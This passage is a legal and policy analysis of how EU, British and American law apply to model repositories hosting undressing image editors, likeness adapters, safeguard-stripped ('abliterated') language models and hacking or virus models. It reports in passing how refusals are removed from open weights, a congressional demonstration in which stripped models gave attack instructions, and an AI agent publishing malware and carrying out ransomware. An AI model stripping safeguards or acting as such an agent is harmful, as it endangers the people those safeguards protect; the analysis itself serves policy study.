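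Open-weight models are a hard case because anyone can remove their safeguards. Recital 12 requires providers to account for people who get around safeguards without significant technical modification. It leaves unclear whether a command that removes a model's refusals in a few minutes counts as significant. The command changes the weights, which suggests it does, but running it takes almost no skill. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the new rules as making the person who removes the safeguards responsible, as if for a new system. AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers that holding developers responsible for every misuse by others would paralyze open research.

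When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, as far as is reasonable given the system and how it was released (for example, through "open-source releases"). A developer that has published weights can correct the official version and warn users, but probably can't be expected to do much about copies people have already downloaded.

The ban leaves out a good deal:

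- Pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual act are outside it, so it doesn't reach many of the bikini apps that the Tech Transparency Project counted in the app stores.
- Cartoons and images of people who don't exist are outside point (ba).
- Paragraph 1b exempts edits that don't make existing intimate material more revealing or more explicit, such as changing the background.
- People who use these tools privately are probably outside it too. Paragraph 1a prohibits use only by a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that word excludes personal, non-professional activity.

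Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that the ban also applies to private individuals, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition. A teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude of a classmate would instead fall under national criminal law. An EU directive requires every member state except Denmark to criminalize the sharing of manipulated intimate material by June 14, 2027.

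The most important gap for repositories is that Article 5 of the AI Act doesn't ban passing on a system that is already available in the EU, which the Act calls "making available". Article 5 bans only placing a system on the market (making it available in the EU for the first time), putting it into service and using it. A host that leaves up somebody else's undressing Space therefore probably doesn't break the AI Act. The Space is still illegal content under the DSA, and after a proper notice the host has to act or risk losing its liability exemption.

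Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. National authorities enforce most of the ban. Germany gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator, and Köver reports that the agency has received more than 40 new posts for AI Act work. The Commission's AI Office handles certain systems, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying model.

### The Commission and Hugging Face

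In July 2026, the Commission said it was examining AI Forensics' findings and pointed to the DSA and to parts of the AI Act that would take effect on August 2, Brandstätter reported. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced any further step concerning Hugging Face.

When the ban took effect in December, the Commission sent formal requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of spreading undressing apps and what they were doing about it. The announcement didn't mention Hugging Face. That doesn't necessarily mean the Commission has lost interest, because it directly supervises all four recipients as very large services, while Hugging Face seems to fall under Arcom.

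If Hugging Face were designated a very large platform, it would have to assess whether and how its Spaces contribute to gender-based violence and let auditors check that assessment. Under recital 32, the Commission also takes over enforcement of the AI Act for systems embedded in a very large platform. Lawmakers were thinking of chatbots like Grok inside X, but a Space runs inside Hugging Face's site in much the same way.

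The EU's ban covers a Space, which is effectively an app, but it may not cover offering models for download on the same platform. The Next Web was therefore about half right when it argued in July that the ban would miss the point because it targets apps while the models sit upstream.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services that have enough of a link to the United Kingdom and let users come across what other users have uploaded. Hugging Face and Civitai fit that description. The duties on illegal content have applied since March 17, 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them and can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

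Under British law, a platform must assess how likely its users are to encounter illegal content. For priority offences, including sharing intimate images without consent, it must take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering such content, minimise how long it stays up, and remove it swiftly once aware of it. This requires some prevention in advance, whereas the DSA requires most hosts only to respond to illegal content. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that some services use hashes to block known intimate images. This would stop a fake nude from reappearing on a site but would not block the adapter that made it.

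The Act defines content broadly enough to include "data of any description", so model weights qualify. They count as illegal content only if possessing, publishing or sharing them is a crime, and here Britain has been adding crimes:

- Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create it. This covers what many of AI Forensics' visitors were trying to do, whether or not they got a picture.
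- The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contains an offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images. It covers electronic information that someone has made or adapted for this purpose, which would include an adapter.
- In December 2025 the government announced a ban on creating or supplying nudification tools. The Next Web reported in late July 2026 that Britain planned to have it by the end of the year.

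With no such ban yet in force, Ofcom has had to use other rules. In November 2025 it fined the company behind an undressing site £50,000 for not checking visitors' ages. Age checks would not have stopped an adult from using the site to make a fake nude image of a colleague.

The generator offence is better suited to repositories than the EU's ban is, because it covers the file as well as the finished app. It is also much narrower. Lawmakers can ban possession of a model adapted to make child abuse images outright because it has no legitimate users to protect, but they couldn't do that for a general image editor. If Britain's nudification ban covers only tools made for undressing people, it won't cover a general editor that can also do this, although that editor would fail the EU's outcome test.

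### The three cases

Take the adapter, the image editor in a Space and the stripped hacking model in turn.

| | EU: Digital Services Act | EU: AI Act ban | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter that imitates a real person | The host must act on a notice if some law makes the adapter illegal, most likely the GDPR | Unclear, since an adapter alone is not a system | Illegal if someone made it for child abuse images; the planned ban may cover other sexual adapters |
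| General image editor in a Space | The host must act on a notice if the editor breaks the AI Act ban | Covers an editor that undresses people on request and lacks adequate safeguards, if its author is a provider | The pictures are illegal; the editor itself probably isn't |
| Stripped model for cyberattacks | The host must act only if the model is clearly an illegal hacking tool | Doesn't apply | Supplying it can be a crime, depending on what the supplier believed |

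Alexandersson treats someone who makes an adapter for undressing people as a provider under the AI Act, but doubts that the ban covers distributing weights alone. Shultz and colleagues recommend that the EU's rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models, which suggests they doubt that the ban already does. A court could hold that an adapter and its image model form a system, since hobby programs join them with a click, or equally that the person who clicks creates the system. No ban covers a non-sexual adapter that imitates a singer, but the singer could rely on the GDPR or on national laws that protect a person's likeness, which differ between countries.

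The outcome test fits the image editor best. In AI Forensics' tests, most of the leading editors complied with a plain request to undress someone, which looks foreseeable and reproducible, and few Spaces had a filter. It is less clear who is responsible. "Placing on the market" presupposes a commercial activity, so the author of a free hobby Space can argue that there was none. Hugging Face is a business, but it didn't build the Space.

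It is also unsettled whether the hosting exemption covers what happens in a Space. The exemption protects a company that stores information a user has provided. When a Space runs on Hugging Face's free graphics cards, the company's machines produce a new picture that no user provided. Hugging Face can reply that, like any cloud company, it supplies computing power automatically and doesn't know what the visitor asked for. If a court rejected that argument, Hugging Face would have a strong reason to filter what runs on its graphics cards, even without an order from a regulator.

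An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to criminalize supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for attacks on computer systems, if the supplier intends it for that use. A GLM-5.3 derivative whose makers advertised their ransomware tests comes close to this description. The makers could reply that security firms use the same tool to test their clients' defenses, and a moderator couldn't resolve that without a detailed legal examination, which the DSA doesn't require of hosts. Britain's Computer Misuse Act covers "any program or data held in electronic form" and sets a lower bar, because the supplier need only believe that someone is likely to use it for an offence. But hacking isn't a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so platforms have no special duty to keep such models away from users.

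European law does even less to restrict specialist biological models. A program that only predicts how viruses mutate isn't a general-purpose model, so the AI Act's rules on systemic risk don't apply to it, however dangerous it is. The one-hour rule for terrorist content covers instructions for making hazardous substances, but only when they serve terrorist ends, which a scientist's model doesn't. A repository could lawfully let anyone download it until a regulator found another ground to object.

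## What does American law require of platforms that host models?

American federal law requires much less of a host than European law does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that ignores a valid notice about a clearly illegal file can lose its protection from liability. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually protects a host even if it knows about the file and leaves it up. Congress has since required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, and California will restrict some image, video and audio generators from January 1, 2027. Neither rule covers models that help with hacking or biology.

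### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. In the standard example, given in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for the statement, but Meta isn't. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps this protection even after it receives a complaint, and other courts followed. A separate clause protects services that remove material in good faith. Hugging Face is therefore about equally protected from lawsuits whether it leaves an adapter up or takes it down.

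Model weights that a user uploads seem to fit the word "information" in Section 230 as well as a post does, though no appeals court appears to have ruled on the question. IAPP's *AI and digital governance platform liability laws in the U.S.* stresses that Section 230 immunity has limits. It doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. State laws apply only if they are consistent with Section 230, which makes it hard for a state to hold repositories liable for what their users upload.

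### When a host helps to create the content

Section 230's immunity doesn't cover material that a company helped to make. Under the statute, a company is a source of content if it is "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. Courts are now working out how this applies to generative AI.

On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled in two lawsuits over fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman compares them in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said the swindlers had used Meta's AI tool to produce the ads' text and pictures. The judge let the case proceed because, although the swindlers supplied the idea, the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms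 had spread the ads, and the judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge held that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims because they were now claiming that Meta's false statements led them to buy shares. Without Section 230's protection, a company has to defend itself in court, but the plaintiff still has to show that it broke a law.

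A picture that an AI editor produces is at least as much its own creation as an advertisement it has polished. Three Tennessee teenagers are suing xAI, alleging that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects the case to test Section 230. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the law, have said they didn't mean it to protect generative AI. Reason's article warns that excluding AI from Section 230 could deprive consumers of useful tools.

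xAI built Grok and runs it, so it has the weakest claim to be a mere host. An inference provider that runs somebody else's weights is in a slightly better position, though its machines still write the answers. Hugging Face's position is harder to predict when it lends a free graphics card to a Space. The Space's author chose the model, the visitor supplied the photograph, and Hugging Face can argue that its hardware is as neutral as Meta's algorithms were in *Suddeth*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), advises platforms to keep hosting separate from generating. Spaces combine the two.

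A company can also lose the immunity for files it stores if it works too closely with the people who make them. EZ Lynk sold a device that plugs into a vehicle, along with an app and a cloud service where users shared software called "tunes". Some tunes switched off emissions controls, and the federal government sued under the Clean Air Act. In August 2025 the Second Circuit's *US v. EZ Lynk* (2025) let the suit proceed because the government had adequately alleged that the company "directly and materially contributed" to the illegal tunes, as Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains.

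Goldman's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) describes EZ Lynk as a type of app store. The tunes in that case resemble model adapters, since both are small files that change what a larger machine does. The EZ Lynk ruling is no threat to a repository that only stores a harmful adapter, but it would matter if the repository's staff helped an uploader build an illegal tool or promoted it.

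### Copyright notices and intimate images

Copyright law gives hosts a stronger reason to act. Under Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a host is safe from damages for its users' infringement only if it removes material promptly after a proper notice and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. Damages can reach $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, so hosts rarely contest notices. This explains why Hugging Face has a fixed timetable for copyright complaints but not for others.

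The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, created a similar duty for intimate images, real or AI-made. Publishing one of an identifiable person without consent became a federal crime at once, and platforms had a year to set up a removal procedure:

1. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that says where the image is, states in good faith that its publication was not consensual, and gives contact details.
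2. The platform has 48 hours to remove the image.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable, and the person who posted it has no right to file a counter-notice, which copyright law would allow. Civil liberties groups have objected that this invites false complaints.

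The Act covers public websites and apps of any size that mainly offer a forum for users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish NCII. Email services and internet providers are exempt. Civitai clearly qualifies because it hosts galleries of users' pictures. Hugging Face probably qualifies too, although it mostly hosts models, and the Act's examples of user content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files.

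The duty applies to an "intimate visual depiction". If an adapter's page shows a sexual sample picture of an actress, she can have the picture removed within two days, but the adapter that made it can stay. Her lawyer could argue that the adapter is itself a visual depiction, because the Act borrows an older federal definition that includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image". That argument would probably fail. The phrase was meant for things like digital photographs, whose data correspond to a particular picture, while an adapter corresponds to no picture until someone writes a prompt.

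The Act doesn't help with a Space either. A Space that makes a fake nude from a woman's photograph shows the result to one visitor and may never publish it, so she has nothing to report until the visitor posts it somewhere.

### California's AB 853

California's AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, amends the state's AI Transparency Act to put a duty directly on model repositories. From January 1, 2027, a hosting platform may not "knowingly make available" a generative AI system that doesn't place the disclosures the Act describes. AGORA has the text as *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025).

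A visible disclosure, which the user can choose to add, tells viewers that AI made the content. A hidden disclosure names the system's maker, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). Both must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. The rules apply to images, video and audio. According to LexBlog, lawmakers deleted the word "text" from these duties, so the rules don't affect language models.

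The bill became narrower on its way through the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) analyzed the version of May 2025:

| | May 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which hosts it covers | Websites that make a generative system available for use | Websites and apps that offer its source code or weights for download |
| What the host must know | Nothing; the ban was absolute | The host must act "knowingly" |
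| Tools made to strip out disclosures | Banned | Not mentioned |

The change in the first row probably excludes most inference providers from the law, since their customers can use a model but not download it. Whether the law covers a Space is less clear, because visitors can often download its code even though they came to use it in the browser.

**Small developers.** The Act's disclosure duties fall only on "covered providers", whose systems have more than a million monthly users. AB 853's ban on hosting has no such threshold. Read literally, it bars any generative system that lacks the disclosures, even a student's image model with 40 downloads. It would also bar every language model, because the Act's definition of a generative system includes those that produce text, and none of them include these disclosures. The legislature can't have intended that. The more sensible reading is that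 a host must not offer a system that lacks disclosures its maker was required to include, which leaves small developers out.

That reading creates a different problem, because the model most likely to lack a hidden mark is a copy from which a hobbyist has removed it, and the hobbyist has far fewer than a million users. A court could still treat the copy as the original company's system, but the statute doesn't say so. It is also unclear how anyone would count the monthly users of a model that people run at home.

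**What hosts know.** The word "knowingly" means that a platform doesn't have to inspect millions of uploads. Hugging Face probably breaks the law only once it learns that a particular model lacks the disclosures, for instance from a city attorney's letter. Testing would be difficult anyway, because a hidden mark only has to be readable by its maker's own detection tool. Hugging Face could ask each uploader whether the model adds the marks, but the law discourages this, because every "no" would give it the knowledge that makes it liable.

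Users can also remove watermarks from open-weight models. Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark in a separate step that users could delete. Researchers have since trained watermarks into the weights themselves, but others have shown that further fine-tuning removes them. The Consumer Technology Association opposed AB 853, arguing that the bill came before the tools for complying with it, and that objection still holds for open-weight models.

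Any "violator of this chapter" owes $5,000 per violation, and the California Legislature's later analysis confirms that this liability extends to hosting platforms. But the next subsection counts each day as a separate violation only for covered providers, large online platforms, and makers of cameras and phones. A social network that ignored its duties for all of 2027 could owe $1.8 million (365 × $5,000), while a repository that offered one non-compliant model all year might owe $5,000. A prosecutor could try to count each model or each download separately. Leaving hosting platforms out of the daily count may have been an oversight, but courts are reluctant to add parties that a statute's list omits.

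Hugging Face could also challenge the law, since Section 230 overrides state laws that treat a host as the publisher of users' uploads. But it may prefer to comply, because a few large image models account for most use and their makers can add the marks.

### Export controls and published weights

The Commerce Department's export rules come closer than any other federal power to regulating model weights directly, but they exempt most of what a repository does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, the rules don't cover software and technology that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, and posting them on a public website is enough to exempt them. The rules therefore don't apply when a developer uploads open weights to Hugging Face and people in Iran download them.

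The export rules probably apply to model weights if the uploader approves each applicant and forbids them to share the file, because the weights are then not available without restriction. A biologist who vets the users of a virus model could therefore face legal duties that posting the model for everyone would avoid.

The US government's short-lived AI Diffusion Framework required a license to export the weights of closed models above its computing threshold, but even this rule didn't apply to open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains.

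The exemption already has an exception for files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, which stay controlled even when someone has posted them online. Commerce could write a similar exception for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities. This would bind American repositories, but the strongest open-weight models come from China, and people abroad could still get them from ModelScope. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that after publication such controls work only at the right chokepoints.

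Import powers are a better fit for Chinese models. A 2019 executive order lets Commerce block technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 Commerce used it to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But the underlying statute protects "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on that protection when they stopped Commerce from forcing TikTok out of the app stores. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. It had not done so by mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). A listing would not by itself stop Hugging Face from offering the companies' models to Americans.

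Congress can impose a duty on distributors and has done so once. A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per American user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app for almost a month, although the president had promised not to enforce the law. Apple and Google declined to remove X and Grok when three senators asked them to, a request that had no legal force.

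### The order that withdrew two models

In June 2026 the government took two closed models off the market in a single day. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one required a license before any foreigner anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

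The reported reason was that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations, but only for Mythos 5, according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order or needed to.

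The legal basis was weak. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for extending these to all foreigners. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 took the opposite view of cloud software. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

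The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes using a model from having it. Export rules control the "release" of technology, but a user who sends a prompt receives only an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which is possible but laborious, and the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a release. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the order a week later.

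The essay adds that handing over the weights themselves probably is a release. Publishing weights takes them outside the rules, even though open weights are the plainest example of the technology the government wants to control. The order worked because one company held the only copies and could switch them off. No company has that control over GLM-5.3, so a similar letter would not have the same effect. If Hugging Face deleted its copy, hundreds of others would remain.

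### Congress and stripped models

On April 22, 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried models with their safeguards removed at a closed briefing run by the House Committee on Homeland Security and NCITE, the counterterrorism consortium that counted abliterated models on Hugging Face. The committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Politico's account. In NCITE's research, an ordinary model refused to plan an attack on Washington's celebration of the country's 250th anniversary, while an abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds.

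The demonstration showed that the models will give instructions for a nuclear bomb, which nobody disputes, but not that the instructions would work. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that such software was available on "kind of the black market", but NPR pointed out that the models are on Hugging Face and the tools for making them are on GitHub, both open to the public.

No bill that followed appears to impose a duty on repositories. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but a developer can't shut down weights it has published. Another House bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The most relevant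 proposal is a draft, described by Cybersecurity Dive, that would have the Government Accountability Office audit how well developers protect their weights and how secure open-source software is.

The executive branch also has a gap here, because its voluntary program for reviewing powerful models before release apparently excludes open-weight ones, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Senator Maggie Hassan's questions to Hugging Face in July were about sexual images, not hacking. Congress has shown interest in both kinds of harm, but its only law that binds hosts covers sexual images.

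### Is publishing a model free speech?

Any federal or state duty to keep models off a repository would face a First Amendment challenge. The challengers would start with encryption cases. In the 1990s the State Department denied Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, the permission he needed to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court adopted the same view in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

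The closest case to a repository's is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine that posted someone else's program for unlocking DVDs on its website. The court agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights have an even weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Corley's code. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights, which serve mainly to tell a machine what to do. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's argument that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but if that made the padlock speech, everything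 would be speech.

An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models differ from other software because they are models of expression, and that courts should apply the strictest test to laws about them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the First Amendment also protects the models' outputs. It criticizes an early ruling in which a judge said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

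Rozenshtein himself accepts that people may have a right to use models, just as the government couldn't ban a video game by treating it as mere machine code. In 2024 he thought this hardly mattered for weights, because most people used closed models or the cloud. That argument is weaker now, because anyone who wants a model that runs privately on a laptop, or one that a company can't suddenly change, needs the weights.

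Whether a ban on hosting certain models survived a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on how lawmakers wrote it. A ban on models that can break into computers would target a function, as the order against Corley did, and courts would ask whether it served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A ban on "uncensored" models would target what models say, and courts are far more suspicious of laws that single out speech by its content. Abliterated models, the category that alarmed Congress, are defined by answering requests that other models refuse, so they are harder to ban than models that can break into computers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way.

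The First Amendment restrains the government and not Hugging Face, which can remove any model it dislikes.

### The adapter, the editor and the hacking model

A singer who finds an adapter that imitates her has the best chance against the host under intellectual property law, because Section 230 doesn't shield platforms from those claims. Most states let people control the commercial use of their likeness, but appeals courts disagree about whether that right counts as intellectual property under Section 230. The Third Circuit held in 2021 that a newscaster could sue Facebook over ads that used her photograph, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, limits the exemption to federal intellectual property law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 goes furthest, making people liable for distributing a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission.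 That describes an imitation adapter almost exactly, but no court appears to have applied the act to a repository. Someone whose likeness has no commercial value may have no claim against the host in many states, though she can use the TAKE IT DOWN Act against each intimate picture.

Section 230 does not protect Hugging Face if it helped to make a picture that came from an image editor in a Space, but a victim would still have to show, for example, that offering the editor without a filter was negligent. California's AB 621, enacted in October 2025, also lets victims sue companies that keep supplying a deepfake pornography service after they receive evidence of what it does. The law is aimed at services that exist mainly to make sexual fakes, so it would not cover a general editor even if most visitors used it to make them. Federal criminal law applies to sexual pictures of children regardless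 of Section 230, but a prosecutor would have to prove what the company knew.

Of the three, a stripped hacking model carries the least legal risk for a host. Federal law punishes breaking into computers but, unlike European and British law, has no general offense of supplying hacking tools. A company whose network an attacker disabled with the model could sue the repository, which would rely on Section 230. Even without that protection, the repository could cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that offering the same service to everyone, while knowing that some users are terrorists, doesn't amount to aiding their attacks.

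The law on biological weapons is stricter about information, but it also depends on intent. It is a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent crime, or knows that the learner intends to use it that way. A repository that offers a virus model to anonymous visitors does not know what they intend, so it could lawfully leave the model up.

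## Should platforms have a duty to keep dangerous models out?

The law mostly lets repositories keep hacking and virus models online, so stronger control would require a new duty or a voluntary promise. A single duty to keep out "dangerous" models would work badly because the word covers such different files. Narrower duties are easier to defend. At modest cost, a host could compare uploads with a list of adapters known to produce sexual content, test the image editors that run on its own machines, and check who downloads a specialist virus model. The argument for a duty is weakest for language models that help with hacking, because a host needs expensive tests to recognize them and people could often get the same model elsewhere.

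### Why platforms might owe one

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale suggest that repositories could serve as a "regulatory access point", letting a regulator reach thousands of uploaders by dealing with one company. They want platforms to make better use of their resources to fill this role in a "careful, fair, and proportionate" way. In 2024, they found that repositories fell into gaps in the main laws on platforms and on AI. European and Californian rules have since closed only some of those gaps.

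Hugging Face has shown that it can act within a day, as it did when an AI agent published malware there in November 2026. Besides storing files, it shows visitors what is popular through its trending list, which in May ranked malware disguised as an OpenAI tool first. The company profits from being where people look for models. Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annualized revenue of about $150 million. Estrada (2026) concludes that Nvidia is paying more for Hugging Face's position at the center of open-source AI than for its current business.

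Another argument is that platforms control access to something dangerous, as chemists and gun dealers do, and so should take reasonable steps to keep it from people who will misuse it. Whether a step is reasonable depends on how much time and money it takes. Comparing a file's hash with a list takes almost none of either, and one person could review the 942 repositories behind the largest archive of banned image models in about six weeks. Testing 3 million models for hacking skill would not be reasonable.

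A duty that applied to every host would also protect careful hosts from losing business to less careful ones. When Civitai banned models of real people, as its critics wanted, it lost business because many of its users moved to Tensor.Art. Those users would have had less reason to leave if Tensor.Art had been under the same duty from the start.

Reports from security companies make the question more urgent. Sysdig said in July 2026 that it had documented the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, according to *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). It soon found a new version that targets trained AI models on company networks. These models are expensive to replace. Like ThreatDown, which counted downloads of stripped models, Sysdig sells defenses, so it gains when customers worry. Its finding is also relevant to repositories only if the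 agent ran on downloaded weights.

### What NIST asks of hosts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary advice that covers hosts. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, is mainly for developers, but one section deals with the other companies in the supply chain. NIST suggests that model hosting platforms adopt terms of service that reduce the risk of misuse, and that they set up systems for monitoring and reporting evidence of misuse so that they can enforce those terms. For details it refers hosts to practices it recommends to developers, including:

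- scanning cheaply with software first, then having people check what the software flags
- testing regularly whether the detection system works, including by trying to evade it
- handling complaints through a formal process and in good time
- sharing verified reports of misuse, in a standard format, with incident databases and other developers

NIST goes further for app stores and other platforms where people use AI applications, suggesting that they apply safeguards to any model users can run there directly. A Space on Hugging Face fits that description, so NIST was in effect recommending filters on Spaces 18 months before AI Forensics found that almost none had them. NIST also suggests that developers who publish weights work with hosts against versions "intended to increase misuse", which would include a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised for offensive hacking.

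Hugging Face already does part of this, since it has a content policy and a way to report models. In its advice to hosts, NIST doesn't set a deadline for removal or ask them to check a file before publishing it.

The draft also covers only models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters and broad abilities. NIST says the draft does not address many smaller, specialized models that people could misuse. This scope excludes most virus models. It also seems inconsistent with NIST's stated concern about NCII, because the popular image editor FLUX.1 Kontext has only about 12 billion parameters.

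NIST released its draft *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on January 15, 2025, and accepted comments until March 15. The draft cited President Biden's executive order on AI as one of its foundations, but President Trump revoked that order within a week of the draft's release. According to NIST, its AI center, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has published two later documents in the series. The center doesn't appear to have finished this one.

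### Removal when an expert body gives notice

A public body with its own testing laboratory, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could decide which models are too dangerous to host. It might work like this:

1. The body tests a suspect model with its refusals removed.
2. If the model exceeds a published limit, the body sends every host a notice with the file's hash, its known addresses and a summary of the evidence.
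3. Hosts disable the file within a fixed time, perhaps the 48 hours that American law allows for intimate images.
4. The uploader appeals to the body or a court.

Notices from the EU's trusted flaggers already get priority, but the host still has to decide whether each file is illegal. Under this design, the host would only have to check that the notice was genuine.

People can download a famous developer's new model thousands of times in an afternoon, so a body that starts testing after release will usually finish too late. Early access would solve this, but the American program for reviewing models before release apparently excludes open-weight ones. For sexual adapters, a group such as HateAid could send the notices, since recognizing one doesn't require a laboratory. In the United States, a government body that ordered removals would also have to defend them under the First Amendment.

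### Checks above a size or popularity threshold

A host could hold back any upload above a certain size until someone has tested it. Software can read a model's size from the file in seconds, and few organizations publish very large models.

Hosts could probably afford to test these models. Epoch AI's researchers spent about $1,000 on each working browser attack they got from GLM-5.3, so a test that produced ten attacks would cost roughly $10,000. If 500 new models a year crossed the threshold, testing them would cost $5 million, or about 3% of Hugging Face's revenue. The host could apply each result to the model's compressed and stripped copies, and it could charge the developer for the test, since the developer has usually spent far more on training.

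A size threshold goes out of date, however. If regulators set it at 100 billion parameters in late 2026 and small models keep catching up as they have, a 50-billion-parameter model could match the best models of late 2026 by the end of 2027, and it would not be tested. Regulators could lower the threshold each year, but each reduction would increase the number of models to test.

A threshold based on popularity is less likely to become outdated, but the host would be acting after people already have the file. About a million models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 downloads each in Longpre and colleagues' data, so checking models only once they reach 200 downloads would spare the host a great deal of work. But if one downloader in a thousand republishes a model, there is an 18% chance that a copy exists elsewhere by the 200th download (1 − 0.999^200).

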